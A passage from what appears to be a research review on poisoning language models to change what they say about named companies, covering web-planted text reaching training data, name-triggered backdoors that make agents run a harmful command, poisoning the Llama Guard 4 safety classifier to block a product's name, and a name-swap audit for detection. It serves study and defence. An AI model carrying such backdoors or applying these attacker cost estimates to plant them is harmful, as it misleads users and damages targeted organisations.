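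Whether users can see the source of a claim probably matters more than how permanent its influence is. Researchers could count citations of Pravda because the chatbots named their sources, and a careful user can look at a source and decide not to trust it. A hostile opinion of a company that a model learned in training appears as the model's own. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, because it separates information from whoever first published it.

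The contrast with search is weaker than it sounds. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But about the same number of answers agreed with the false claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect on agreement, but there is no sign that removing a site also removes its claims, possibly because other websites had repeated them.

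The effect of planted text isn't permanent. Developers regularly replace their models, and a planted opinion reaches the next model only if the text is still on the web and the developer collects it again. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated one backdoor through further training, although they knew what to target, so DFRLab goes too far in saying that the only fix is a complete and expensive retraining. A developer can also remove the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* reports filtering out the Pravda network along with other sites under EU sanctions, and its developers believed that nobody had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way before.

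Some evidence suggests that the network's articles could reach a model. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, for the network's English-language site. It found 37 pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

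No one knows whether any model learned from these pages. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open Meta model, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text word for word. Most Pravda articles appeared after this model's training data ended in December 2023, so the researchers used older propaganda. The model almost exactly reproduced an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that had at least 17 copies in the archive. It reproduced nothing from RRN, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, even though the archive had nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

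The same model could also give a company's phone number and web address from a press release that someone had paid to distribute. This less prominent result may matter more for companies, because it shows that ordinary publicity for a little-known firm had reached one of the largest open models. But reproducing a phone number is different from adopting an opinion, and the test didn't measure whether any of this text changed the model's answers to normal questions.

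The choice between targeting search results and targeting training data matters most to an attacker who has to pay separately for access to training. Bribing a supplier makes sense only if the client wants an effect that stays hidden and can wait for the next model. Someone who publishes on the web doesn't have to choose, because a page written for search results may also end up in later training data without extra work.

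### Confirmed cases

None of these investigations confirms that anyone has poisoned a deployed model's training data to change what it says about a named company or other organisation. Pravda looks most like an attempt, but nobody has shown that it changed a model through training. The Chinese case has better evidence of an effect on answers about named institutions, but the researchers don't think anyone intended it. They say the results of each of their six studies could have other explanations, and that they rely on the combined evidence. Someone did change what Grok said, but by altering software around the model.

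The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most other crimes. A bank can see when fraud has taken its money, but it might never connect a loss of customers to a chatbot that describes it a little too harshly, and it couldn't inspect a commercial model's training data to find out. A bribed supplier or dishonest insider would leave more evidence, such as payments and records of who edited a dataset, but the developer would hold most of it.

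## Whether planted text reaches training and outlasts later training

A hostile web page about a company can affect a model through training only if the developer collects the page, keeps it after filtering, and doesn't undo its influence in later training. In most poisoning experiments, researchers skip collection and filtering by putting the poison straight into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's website would end up in a training set, then trained models on text that favoured particular companies.

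### From a comment section to a training set

The attacker they have in mind posts comments on other people's websites with automated tools. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment survives extraction}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found signs of comment software on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took stored copies of such pages and replaced the real comments with test comments averaging 37.5 words. They then ran a program that developers use to extract plain text from web pages and discard menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the test comments.

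The third probability comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3, a public training dataset. Rules on length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality test kept 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the three probabilities (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimate of about 0.13% of crawled pages, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

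These filters evaluate the whole page, so whether a comment gets through seems to depend mainly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers had a commercial model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but the share that passed didn't rise significantly.

Advertisements were a much less effective way to plant text than comments. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text adverts, because most adverts load only when someone opens the page in a browser. Even when they opened pages in a browser, they found none of the advertisers' own wording in the page text, so a company can't teach a model about its products by buying this kind of advertising.

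### What the estimate leaves out

The 3.4% figure counts pages with comment software, but many wouldn't publish a stranger's comment. A site may require an account, block automated posts or have moderators who delete them. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that such protections could make their estimate too high. To avoid harming anyone, they posted only on their own test copies of a blogging system. Their appendix suggests that about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%, and moderation would cut it further. The 23% is rough because the page counts in the appendix don't match those in the main text.

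The estimate also covers only one crawler and one set of filters. Commercial developers have their own, and some now use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. In a separate test on about 300 pages for each kind of poison, rewriting removed almost all random text and 93% of rare trigger strings. But 65% of claims that one company was better than another survived, so rewriting would protect a model less against claims about organisations than against rare strings.

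Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that allows it. It is also based on the number of pages, but the amount of poisoned text may matter more, and a 37.5-word comment is only about 50 tokens long.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the documents in those experiments averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 comments of about 50 tokens each would contain only 12,500. Matching the larger amount would take about 8,400 surviving comments. If 0.13% of the pages tried yield one, the attacker would have to try about 6.5 million pages.

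A poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, which researchers often test, is much harder to reach. In a training set of 52 billion tokens, it would take about a million surviving comments. The attacker would have to try 800 million pages and post on the 27 million or so that accept comments. For a commercial training set of 5 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 2.6 billion posts. Comments could plausibly deliver a small amount of poison, but nowhere near 0.1% of a large model's training data.

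### Preferences between companies after instruction tuning

In the second part of their study, Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. Each model received poison about only one pair. They scored each model before and after instruction tuning on clean data, using 20 new questions and the name-swap measure from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They report only the average for the three pairs, so the results don't show whether some companies were easier to promote than others.

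| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (points) | Shift after instruction tuning (points) | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

*Shift towards the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size, at a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens.*

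Pretraining shifted every model by about the same amount, but the larger models lost much more of the shift during instruction tuning. The 2.6 points left in the largest model equal fewer than two of the 60 test questions. Graf and colleagues give no margin of error, so there may be no lasting effect. A hundredth of the poison left a shift of 2.3 points.

Those figures come from poison written as conversations between a user and an assistant, which would look odd under a news article. Plain text without speaker labels, which is closer to an ordinary comment, shifted the largest model by 18.2 points after pretraining. After instruction tuning, however, that model favoured the chosen company slightly less than a clean model did.

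The 250-document experiments left open whether an attacker needs more poison about a well-known name when the training set is larger. The results for lower poison rates bear on this question. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models' training sets contained more poison at the same rate. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after pretraining on about 260,000 tokens of poison. The 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points after pretraining on about 284,000 tokens of poison, although its training set was 11 times as large and presumably contained far more ordinary text about the companies.

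This suggests that the amount of poison matters more than the rate for names too, at least before instruction tuning. The evidence is not conclusive, because a larger model may learn more from the same text, which would offset the dilution. Other results also fit this explanation less well, since about 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest one by only 11.2 points.

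### A company name as the trigger for a command

Hu and colleagues also built an attack around company names, with the same poison rate, but the planted behaviour survived better in their larger models. Their poison linked file paths containing "anthropic" to a harmful terminal command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as terminal agents. For comparison, they trained other models with a rare string as the trigger.

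The post-training was more thorough than in the experiments on Boeing and Pfizer. It included instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, then preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and finally practice on 200 terminal tasks that a program could check. The last two stages made little difference to the name trigger. In the largest model, the trigger's success rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after the terminal tasks.

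| Parameters | Name, at least 1 success in 32 | Name, single attempt | Rare string, at least 1 success in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

*Success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.*

The figures for 32 attempts look more alarming than the single-attempt rates because one success is enough. If every attempt succeeded independently 8% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 32 would already be

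$$1-(1-0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93$$

A model that produces the command in only 8% of single attempts when given the trigger could therefore score 93%. The largest model produced it in about half of single attempts.

At that rate, 32 independent attempts on each prompt would almost certainly include a success. The measured score was only 92.7% because some prompts rarely or never set off the command. The gap is even larger for the rare string. Its single-attempt rate of 1.8% would give a score of about 44%, but the measured score was 10.5%, so a small group of prompts must have produced most of the successes.

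The more useful figure depends on the harm. The score for 32 attempts is a reasonable measure of the risk of a break-in, which takes only one success. The single-attempt rate is the right measure of a user's risk on one request. It is also the better measure for an attack on a company's reputation, because one hostile answer in 32 would do little harm.

The averages also hide large differences between training runs. For the name trigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the score for 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although the runs differed only by chance. The largest model's range was much narrower, from 87.9% to 96.7%. The increase with size is therefore probably real for the name, but it is less certain for the rare string, because the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap and the largest model's lowest score (3.8%) was barely above the smallest model's highest (3.6%).

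### Whether the name was the better trigger

In single attempts on the largest model, the name triggered the command about 28 times as often as the rare string did. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary names are the more dangerous triggers. The attacker doesn't have to insert them, and this advantage doesn't depend on the success rates. After instruction tuning, the largest model scored 92.0% on paths that had never appeared in the poison and 92.2% on paths that had, so it had learned to respond to the name rather than to particular folders.

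The difference in success rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested the triggers on different kinds of request. They used the name in requests for help setting up software or servers, where downloading and running a script is normal. They used the rare string in requests for unrelated tasks, such as checking files or logs, and had removed any request to download or install something. A model may be more likely to produce the planted command when it almost fits the request.

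They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the model ignored the rare string because it usually appeared in a block of surrounding text, such as a support ticket. Moving the string into the request itself raised the largest model's score only from 10.5% to 12.5%. But they report no test in which the two triggers appeared in the same requests, and none that put another company's name in the file paths. The experiment shows that a backdoor with a name trigger can survive post-training, but not how much of its advantage comes from the name.

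### How much poison the command needed

The high success rates came from 100 million tokens of poison, or roughly 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, mostly in single runs. With 250 documents, neither trigger produced the command after post-training in any model size tested. With 2,500 documents, the name failed to trigger the command in the two smaller models. They didn't test the name in the largest model at any amount between 250 documents and the full 500,000 or so, so the minimum needed for the 92.7% result is unknown.

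One result for the rare string is especially hard to explain. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, with 50,000 poisoned documents, scored 20.8%. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with ten times as many poisoned documents, scored between 0.3% and 9.4%. Longer training on clean text may have weakened the backdoor, or the 20.8% score, which comes from a single run, may be an outlier.

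These experiments also assume that the poisoned documents have reached the training set, and nobody has tested whether half a million of them would pass a developer's filters. Developers increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poisoning is unknown.

### Why one effect fades and the other grows

The preference for a company almost disappeared from the larger models, while the link between a company's name and a command grew stronger. The two studies differ in many ways, so there are several possible explanations for these opposite results.

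A preference may be easier to overwrite than a rule. Instruction tuning trains a model on many helpful and often balanced answers, which could weaken a one-sided view of Boeing even if none of them mentions Boeing. Ordinary training examples don't contradict a link between an unusual file path and a command. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean post-training teaches an agent to use tools without correcting what it learned from the poisoned data. They also say that their results apply only to a fixed command, and that more flexible behaviour might not last as well. A hostile attitude to a company would be flexible in this sense, because the model has to express it differently in each answer.

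However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that planted preferences survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and their strength showed no clear relationship with model size. The poison rate for each pair of companies was only about a hundredth of the rate used to plant the preferences that faded. The type of behaviour therefore can't fully explain why some planted preferences fade.

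The studies cover different ranges of model size, so size may explain less than their opposite trends suggest. The preference faded mostly between 65 and 709 million parameters and was slightly stronger again at 1.3 billion. The command became more successful between 0.6 and 4 billion. The ranges overlap only from 0.6 to 1.3 billion, where their results don't contradict each other. Small models may keep a preference because instruction tuning changes them less, and the effect might return in models larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained.

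The two studies also differ in how the amount of training changes with model size. Graf and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter for every model. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Halder and colleagues found that the damage poison does to a model's general language quality depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size. If the same is true of planted behaviour, neither Graf's nor Hu's study measures the effect of size alone.

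The design of the poison affects how well it survives post-training. Hu and colleagues tried two ways of presenting the same link between name and command. In the largest model, one scored 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Had they tested only the weaker design, they would have concluded that the backdoor hardly survives. Their documents also covered many subjects, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated just 40 short texts for each pair of companies. At the highest poison rate, their largest model must have trained on each text roughly 26,000 times. Models may learn such repetitive text as a narrow habit that doesn't carry over to a new kind of conversation.

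The test formats account for part of the contrast. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, then switched to a chat format after instruction tuning, so some of the fall from 19.0 to 2.6 points may come from the change of format rather than forgetting. Hu and colleagues used the final agent's chat format throughout. Their models learned this format only during instruction tuning, when the largest model's score on the name trigger rose from 30.2% to 92.0%.

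Each study treated all its models alike, so neither change of format explains the trends with size. The 32 attempts don't explain them either, since single-attempt success also rose, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

### Sentiment steering in models of up to 72 billion parameters

The evidence on model size is better for slanted opinions, although it comes from a different stage of training. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Between 25 and 100 of these were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, written by a commercial model in the style of a Fox News personality, and the rest were passages from books. The researchers scored each model's bias from 0 to 1 on 50 new questions about Biden and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning.

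Larger models became more biased. After five passes through the data, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.09 in the bias score. This relationship became statistically significant only at the fourth pass. The same training gave OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost the highest possible bias score, but OpenAI's moderation system blocked the training of GPT-4o mini.

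Google's Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, with a fall of about 0.32 for a tenfold increase in size. Its smallest model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size, so Bowen and colleagues can't tell whether the larger models were unusually robust or the smallest unusually vulnerable. Such a strong opposite trend is a good reason not to treat vulnerability as a simple function of size.

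These results suggest that larger models do not generally resist a planted opinion. But the researchers tested the models immediately after poisoning, with no clean training in between, so they measured how readily the models picked up the slant and not how long it lasted. The slant could still fade with clean training. If larger models learn more from a few poisoned examples, they may also learn more from the clean examples that follow.

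Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their poisoning rates are also high for an attacker on the web. Even their lowest rate, 0.5% of examples, is realistic mainly for someone with access to the fine-tuning data, such as a bribed supplier. That attacker has an advantage over someone who posts on the web, because the model goes through less training on clean data after the poison.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

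The most useful experiment would plant both kinds of behaviour for the same company name in two matched sets of models. One set would learn to prefer the company to a rival, and the other would learn to add a fixed, harmless phrase whenever the name appeared. Each set would range from below 1 billion to at least 7 billion parameters, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same amount and variety of poison, and the same clean post-training. Several runs at each size would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

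The researchers would test every model in the same chat format and report single-attempt rates, along with clean models' results on the same questions. If the preference faded as model size increased but the phrase persisted, the type of behaviour would be the likely cause. If both persisted in the larger models, the earlier fading was probably due to the small models or the repetitive poison, and researchers could distinguish between these by training a further set on only 40 repeated texts. If both faded, the command probably survived more because of its poison design or the requests in which the name appeared.

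A smaller first test would add a preference between two companies to the existing agent experiment at 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues' largest model had less than a third as many parameters, so even this one result would show whether preferences still fade in larger models.

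## Whether the effect stays on the chosen name

A backdoor that survives later training can still fail the attacker if it also fires on other names. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, including 20,000 about software companies, of which 1,000 are about one company. If poisoning makes the chatbot refuse almost every request about that company, it adds about 1,000 refusals a day, which staff could easily miss. If the chatbot also refuses half of the requests about the other software companies, that adds another 9,500, and someone will probably investigate. If the attacker is a competitor, the chatbot might even stop answering questions about the attacker's own products.

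Poisoning that spills over to other names harms more people but is easier for defenders to notice. When the effect stays on one name, only one organisation has a reason to complain.

### Measuring specificity

Specificity is the rate of the planted behaviour for the target name minus the rate for a similar name. If a poisoned model criticises the lock maker Quellmark in 60% of answers and its invented rival Dornholt in 10%, the specificity is 50 percentage points. The comparison name has to be close to the target, because a model that criticises every lock maker would wrongly appear specific to Quellmark if the comparison name were Isaac Newton.

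For opinions, this simple subtraction can mislead. After Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca against Joe Biden, 44.5% of its answers about him were negative, compared with 36% of its answers about Donald Trump. The specificity of 8.5 points suggests heavy spillover, but the clean model was already negative about Trump 35.5% of the time. A fairer measure subtracts the clean baseline for each name first:

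$$\text{specificity} = (P_t - C_t) - (P_s - C_s)$$

Here $P$ and $C$ are the rates in the poisoned and clean models, and the subscripts stand for the target and the similar name. For Biden and Trump this gives (44.5 − 0) − (36 − 35.5), or 44 points.

Yan and colleagues compared each of their three targets with nine other subjects, using about 200 questions per subject.

| Target | Similar subject | Rise in negative answers, target (points) | Rise, similar subject (points) | Specificity (points) |
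|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DeepMind | 66.0 | 5.3 | 60.7 |
| OpenAI | Google | 66.0 | 1.0 | 65.0 |
| Joe Biden | Kamala Harris | 44.5 | 1.5 | 43.0 |
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump | 44.5 | 0.5 | 44.0 |
| Abortion | Euthanasia | 22.0 | 2.9 | 19.1 |

The share of negative answers about the nine companies other than OpenAI rose by an average of only 1.4 points. The rise for DeepMind, the largest in the whole test, was about 11 answers in 200 and could be chance. Yan and colleagues think that subjects closer to OpenAI are affected slightly more, although negativity rose more for Pfizer (2.5 points) than for Google.

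This is the most direct evidence on spillover between organisations, and it favours the attacker. But it comes from one small model released in 2023, and a safety classifier from 2025 behaved quite differently.

### A safety filter that blocked a product's name

Chatbot providers often use a separate classifier to check each request and block the unsafe ones. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned one such classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 4, to make it block harmless questions that mentioned a particular AI product. An attacker could use this method to stop a model from answering questions about a company. The training set had 6,000 examples, half of them attempts to get harmful answers and half ordinary requests. At most about 1% of the examples were poisoned.

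In one test, the poisoned classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions that named ChatGPT and 19% of those that named Claude, a specificity of 79 points. A working filter should block almost none of these questions, so the lack of an unpoisoned classifier for comparison matters little here. Other versions of the attack were much less specific to the chosen name.

| Version | Target | Target questions blocked | Similar questions blocked | Specificity (points) |
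|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most realistic poison | ChatGPT | 98% | 19% (Claude) | 79 |
| Less realistic poison | ChatGPT | Near 100% | 48% (Claude) | About 52 |
| Simplest poison | ChatGPT | 98% | 70% (Claude) | 28 |
| Batch size 16 | ChatGPT | 95% | Under 12% (Claude and Gemini) | Over 83 |
| Batch size 8 | Gemini | 98% | 47% (Claude), 56% (ChatGPT) | 51 and 42 |
| Batch size 8 | Claude | 97% | 30% to 43% (the other two) | 54 to 67 |

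The paper gives two pairs of figures for what looks like the same attack on ChatGPT, 98% with 19% and 95% with under 12%. It doesn't explain the difference, but the second pair apparently comes from a separate training run. A caption compares that run, which used a batch size of 16 (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters), with runs that used a batch size of 8. According to Huang, Chang and colleagues, the smaller batches made the attack succeed more often but also spread further. They don't give the batch size for the 98% result, so it's unclear whether batch size explains the difference.

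The defender normally chooses the batch size, and the attacker can neither see nor change it. An attack meant for only the chosen name might therefore affect more than that name.

A language model wrote the test questions, and many would make just as much sense with another product's name. Huang, Chang and colleagues argue that real requests vary more, which makes their test harder for the attacker than normal use would be. This seems reasonable. In the runs with a batch size of 8, the poisoned classifiers blocked fewer than 1% of ordinary requests, but most ordinary requests don't mention an AI product, so this low rate doesn't show what would happen to real questions about Claude.

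The high success rates also depended on how the poison reached the training set. When the poison rate was the same but the route was simpler, the classifier blocked only 6% to 9.5% of questions that named the target.

### When the name is the only difference

Huang, Chang and colleagues attribute the differences in precision to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a superficial feature because that feature happens to predict the right answer in training. A classifier is trained on two groups of examples, with no definition of "unsafe", and learns whatever separates the groups.

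Suppose the poisoned examples in the unsafe group are all short questions about using ChatGPT at work, while the safe group contains long conversations about cooking and homework. The name separates the poisoned examples from the safe ones, but so do the length, the office setting and the subject of AI. Nothing in this data favours the name over the other features, all of which are shared by a short question about using Claude at work. The classifier will probably block many such questions too.

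If the two groups differ only in the name, nothing else predicts the label, so the classifier learns the name. Huang, Chang and colleagues explain the fall in blocked questions about Claude from 48% to 19% this way. The remaining 19% also makes sense, because "mentions ChatGPT" and "mentions an AI product" are hard to tell apart unless the safe examples mention other AI products fairly often.

The same explanation fits the clean lists that made "Michael" an effective trigger and the neutral answers meant to keep *ToxScreen*'s planted hostility limited to Elon Musk.

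If shortcut learning is the right explanation, the effect of adding clean text depends heavily on what the text is about. Fair text about the target weakens the attack, as Yan and colleagues found when they added fair answers about Biden. Fair text about the target's rivals could instead help confine the attack to the target, because it trains the model to treat the rivals normally. Balanced material about a whole industry could have both effects, and nobody seems to have measured which is stronger.

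Shortcut learning doesn't explain as well why Alpaca's hostile answers were limited to OpenAI, because Yan and colleagues got that result without training the model on fair answers about OpenAI's rivals. Perhaps opinions are easier to confine to one name. A classifier can apply the label "unsafe" to any product, whereas a criticism of OpenAI's conduct has to be rewritten before it fits Toyota.

### Leakage into unrelated tasks

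Planted behaviour can also spread to other kinds of request. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tested this by fine-tuning 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained a model to insert a chosen word or name whenever it did one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The task itself was the only trigger.

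In some versions, the model had to insert one fixed item, such as "Guatemala" or "Michael Jackson". In others, it could insert any member of a category, such as any Central American country. The table gives average success rates on the poem task for the category version where each poisoned example mentioned the category five times.

| Kind of entity | Success rate | Share of inserted items that were not in the poison |
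|---|---|---|
| Years | 77.9% | 82% |
| Places | 59.4% | 52% |
| Animals | 51.4% | 75% |
| Names of people | 12.7% | Low; mostly two or three names from the poison |

The last column is the most relevant to spillover. The poison contained only seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39, so they had learned a rule about years in general. With people, they mostly repeated the names in the poison. A single fixed name worked much better, at 50.4%, so the models could learn to insert a person's name but not to generalise to other people's names.

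Sun and colleagues suggest that years and places form small, well-defined sets, while people's names are too numerous and varied for a model to generalise from ten examples. They didn't test organisations. By their reasoning, company names in general should be like people's names, but a short, familiar set, such as the large American airlines, might be more like the countries of Central America. The effect of poison that mentioned several airlines could then spread to the rest.

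These differences could also come from how common each item is on the web. Among the fixed items, "birds" and "1997" are far more common than "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson", and the more common items tended to work better. Four items are too few to separate the effect of how common a word is from the effect of what kind of thing it refers to.

The poisoned models rarely mentioned the chosen items in unrelated tasks. Sun and colleagues gave the models 500 requests from 50 such tasks, on which the original models had never mentioned the items. After poisoning, the models mentioned them in 0.47% of answers on average. Two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged above 1%, and the worst single case was 6.6%.

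This measure counts only the planted item or category. A model poisoned to insert "Guatemala" could start adding "Honduras" to recipes and still score 0%. The count also misses variants such as "Guatemalan", so it could understate both leakage and successes. *PoisonForge* therefore provides good evidence that an insertion can stay within one task, but almost none about whether the effect spreads from one name to another.

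The attack's success depended heavily on the training method. Most tests used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. In a comparison, the attack had an average success rate of 43.1% with this method and 4.7% with fine-tuning of the whole model.

### Several names in one model

An attacker may want to target more than one name, such as every large competitor of a client. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed the design of Wan and colleagues, in which the name "James Bond" makes a model mislabel texts. They planted the triggers "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" in the same model, using 150 poisoned examples for each.

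The three triggers didn't interfere with one another. In Llama 3.2-3B, "James Bond" worked 89.5% of the time when planted alone and 88.2% of the time alongside the others. Across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, every trigger stayed within two percentage points of its solo result. Planting three names also didn't make the models react to names in general. "Tom Jerry", which the researchers hadn't planted, produced the wrong label about 20% of the time whether the models had one trigger or three, roughly their normal error rate.

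However, parts of the planted name had an effect. The researchers also trained models on groups of names chosen to resemble "James Bond" in the model's internal representation, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land".

| Text inserted in the test | Trained on "James Bond" only | Trained on very similar names too |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% |
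| James and Bond, one word between | 74.3% | 89.1% |
| James and Bond, 20 words between | 43.7% | 86.4% |

*Attack success rates for Llama 3.2-3B. The normal error rate is about 20%.*

Even the model trained on one name reacted to "James" about 23 points more often than its normal error rate would predict. Planting similar names as well raised this excess to about 51 points. The extra poison alone doesn't explain the increase, because adding less similar names left "James" at 43%. The model may have learned what the poisoned names had in common, which for "James", "Jim" and "John" is that they are short English first names.

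Sivapiromrat and colleagues present this mainly as an advantage for the attacker, since the backdoor becomes harder to avoid. But it also makes the attack less specific. An attacker who wanted to target one person called James would now affect most of the others. A campaign against several companies with similar names might spread in the same way, although the study didn't include any companies.

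### Nicknames, subsidiaries, translations and common words

Real organisations go by more than one name. There is little evidence on how planted behaviour spreads between those names, and most of it is indirect.

The James Bond experiments come closest to a test of nicknames. Replacing "James" with "Jim" weakened the trigger but didn't disable it, so a shortened company name would probably keep part of the effect. If a nickname shares no words with the official name, such as "Big Blue" for IBM, the model would have to connect the two through what it has learned about the company. The effect may carry over more readily for a planted opinion than for a planted label. In *ToxScreen*, a question about Tesla's factories drew criticism of Musk, which hints that a planted opinion can spread through such connections.

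Nobody seems to have published a test of whether poisoning a model against a parent company also affects its answers about subsidiaries, or the reverse. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that for two of their four targets, a planted preference also spread to related names, such as Christianity when the target was Catholicism. Whether this happens with subsidiaries would matter to a company like Google, whose customers may ask about YouTube more often than about the parent company. Researchers could test this easily by repeating the Alpaca experiment with Google as the target and adding questions about YouTube.

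More research has examined whether the effect carries over to other languages. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4o in which poison in one language produced a backdoor that worked in dozens of others. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) also reports strong transfer between languages, in tests across three language families. It attributes this to multilingual models representing words from different languages in a shared space. A company that finds a problem in English may therefore find it in other languages too.

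Such transfer isn't inevitable, though. The survey also describes an attack triggered by the language itself, so that only German requests, for example, set it off. A model can evidently learn to limit an effect to one language if its training data reinforce that pattern. It is also unclear from general results on backdoors how well an effect transfers between different written forms of a company name. "Toyota" is written the same way in English and French but not in Japanese or Arabic script, so some versions of a name may carry the effect better than others.

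Names that are also ordinary words, such as Apple and Meta, risk triggering the effect by accident, as some common-word triggers do. The nearest measurement is the 1% misfire rate in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, but the triggers there were technical terms, and nobody appears to have measured the rate for a company's name. The rate probably depends on whether the model has learned to react to the word or to the company as a subject. If it reacts to the word "Apple", a recipe for apple pie might trigger the effect, particularly at the start of a sentence, where the fruit is capitalised too. If it reacts to the company, the recipe should not trigger it. Shortcut learning suggests that the rest of the training data would determine which of these the model learns. Training on plenty of normal answers about fruit would push it to distinguish the fruit from the company, but a small fine-tuning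 set may contain hardly any such answers.

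## Whether the poisoning can be detected

An attack that affects only one name is hard to notice by accident but fairly easy to look for. A tester can ask the model about each of the 1,000 largest companies, whereas they would have to guess a secret trigger string.

The tester still needs to know which behaviour to look for, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in a blog post that accompanies *ToxScreen*. They point out that a model which answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" already has something like a backdoor, though a harmless one. A search for any input that changes a model's behaviour would find countless such examples, so the tester has to decide in advance whether to look for criticism, refusals, insecure code or something else. A company worried about its own reputation knows both the name and the behaviour, so it starts with more information than most people who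 search for backdoors.

### A name-swap audit

Suppose Quellmark, the invented lock maker, suspects that the latest version of a chatbot is unfairly critical of it. An auditor picks five similar companies, including Quellmark's rival Dornholt, and writes questions that make sense for any lock maker, such as how well the company handles complaints. The auditor then makes six copies of each question that differ only in the company's name.

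The auditor puts every copy of the question to the latest version of the chatbot and to a comparison model, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Web search should be off, because the auditor could otherwise mistake the influence of a hostile page the chatbot finds while answering for an effect of training.

The people who score the answers shouldn't know which company an answer is about or which model wrote it. Someone who expects bias against Quellmark might read a lukewarm answer as hostile. The auditor replaces the names with a placeholder and shuffles the answers before anyone marks them as negative, neutral or positive. An answer may still reveal the company by mentioning a well-known product or founder. A language model can score a large audit more cheaply than people can, but it may have its own bias about the company, which is another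 reason to remove the names.

The choice of comparison model affects what the audit can find. An earlier version of the same chatbot is the closest match, but it may contain the same poison. A model from another developer is more independent, but both developers may have collected the same hostile web pages. Such a model is more useful for exposing poisoning by a bribed supplier or an insider, who probably reached only one developer's data.

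Suppose negative answers about Quellmark rose from 6% in the earlier version to 16% in the latest one, while the average for the five other companies rose from 7% to 8%. The specificity is then 9 percentage points.

### How many questions an audit needs

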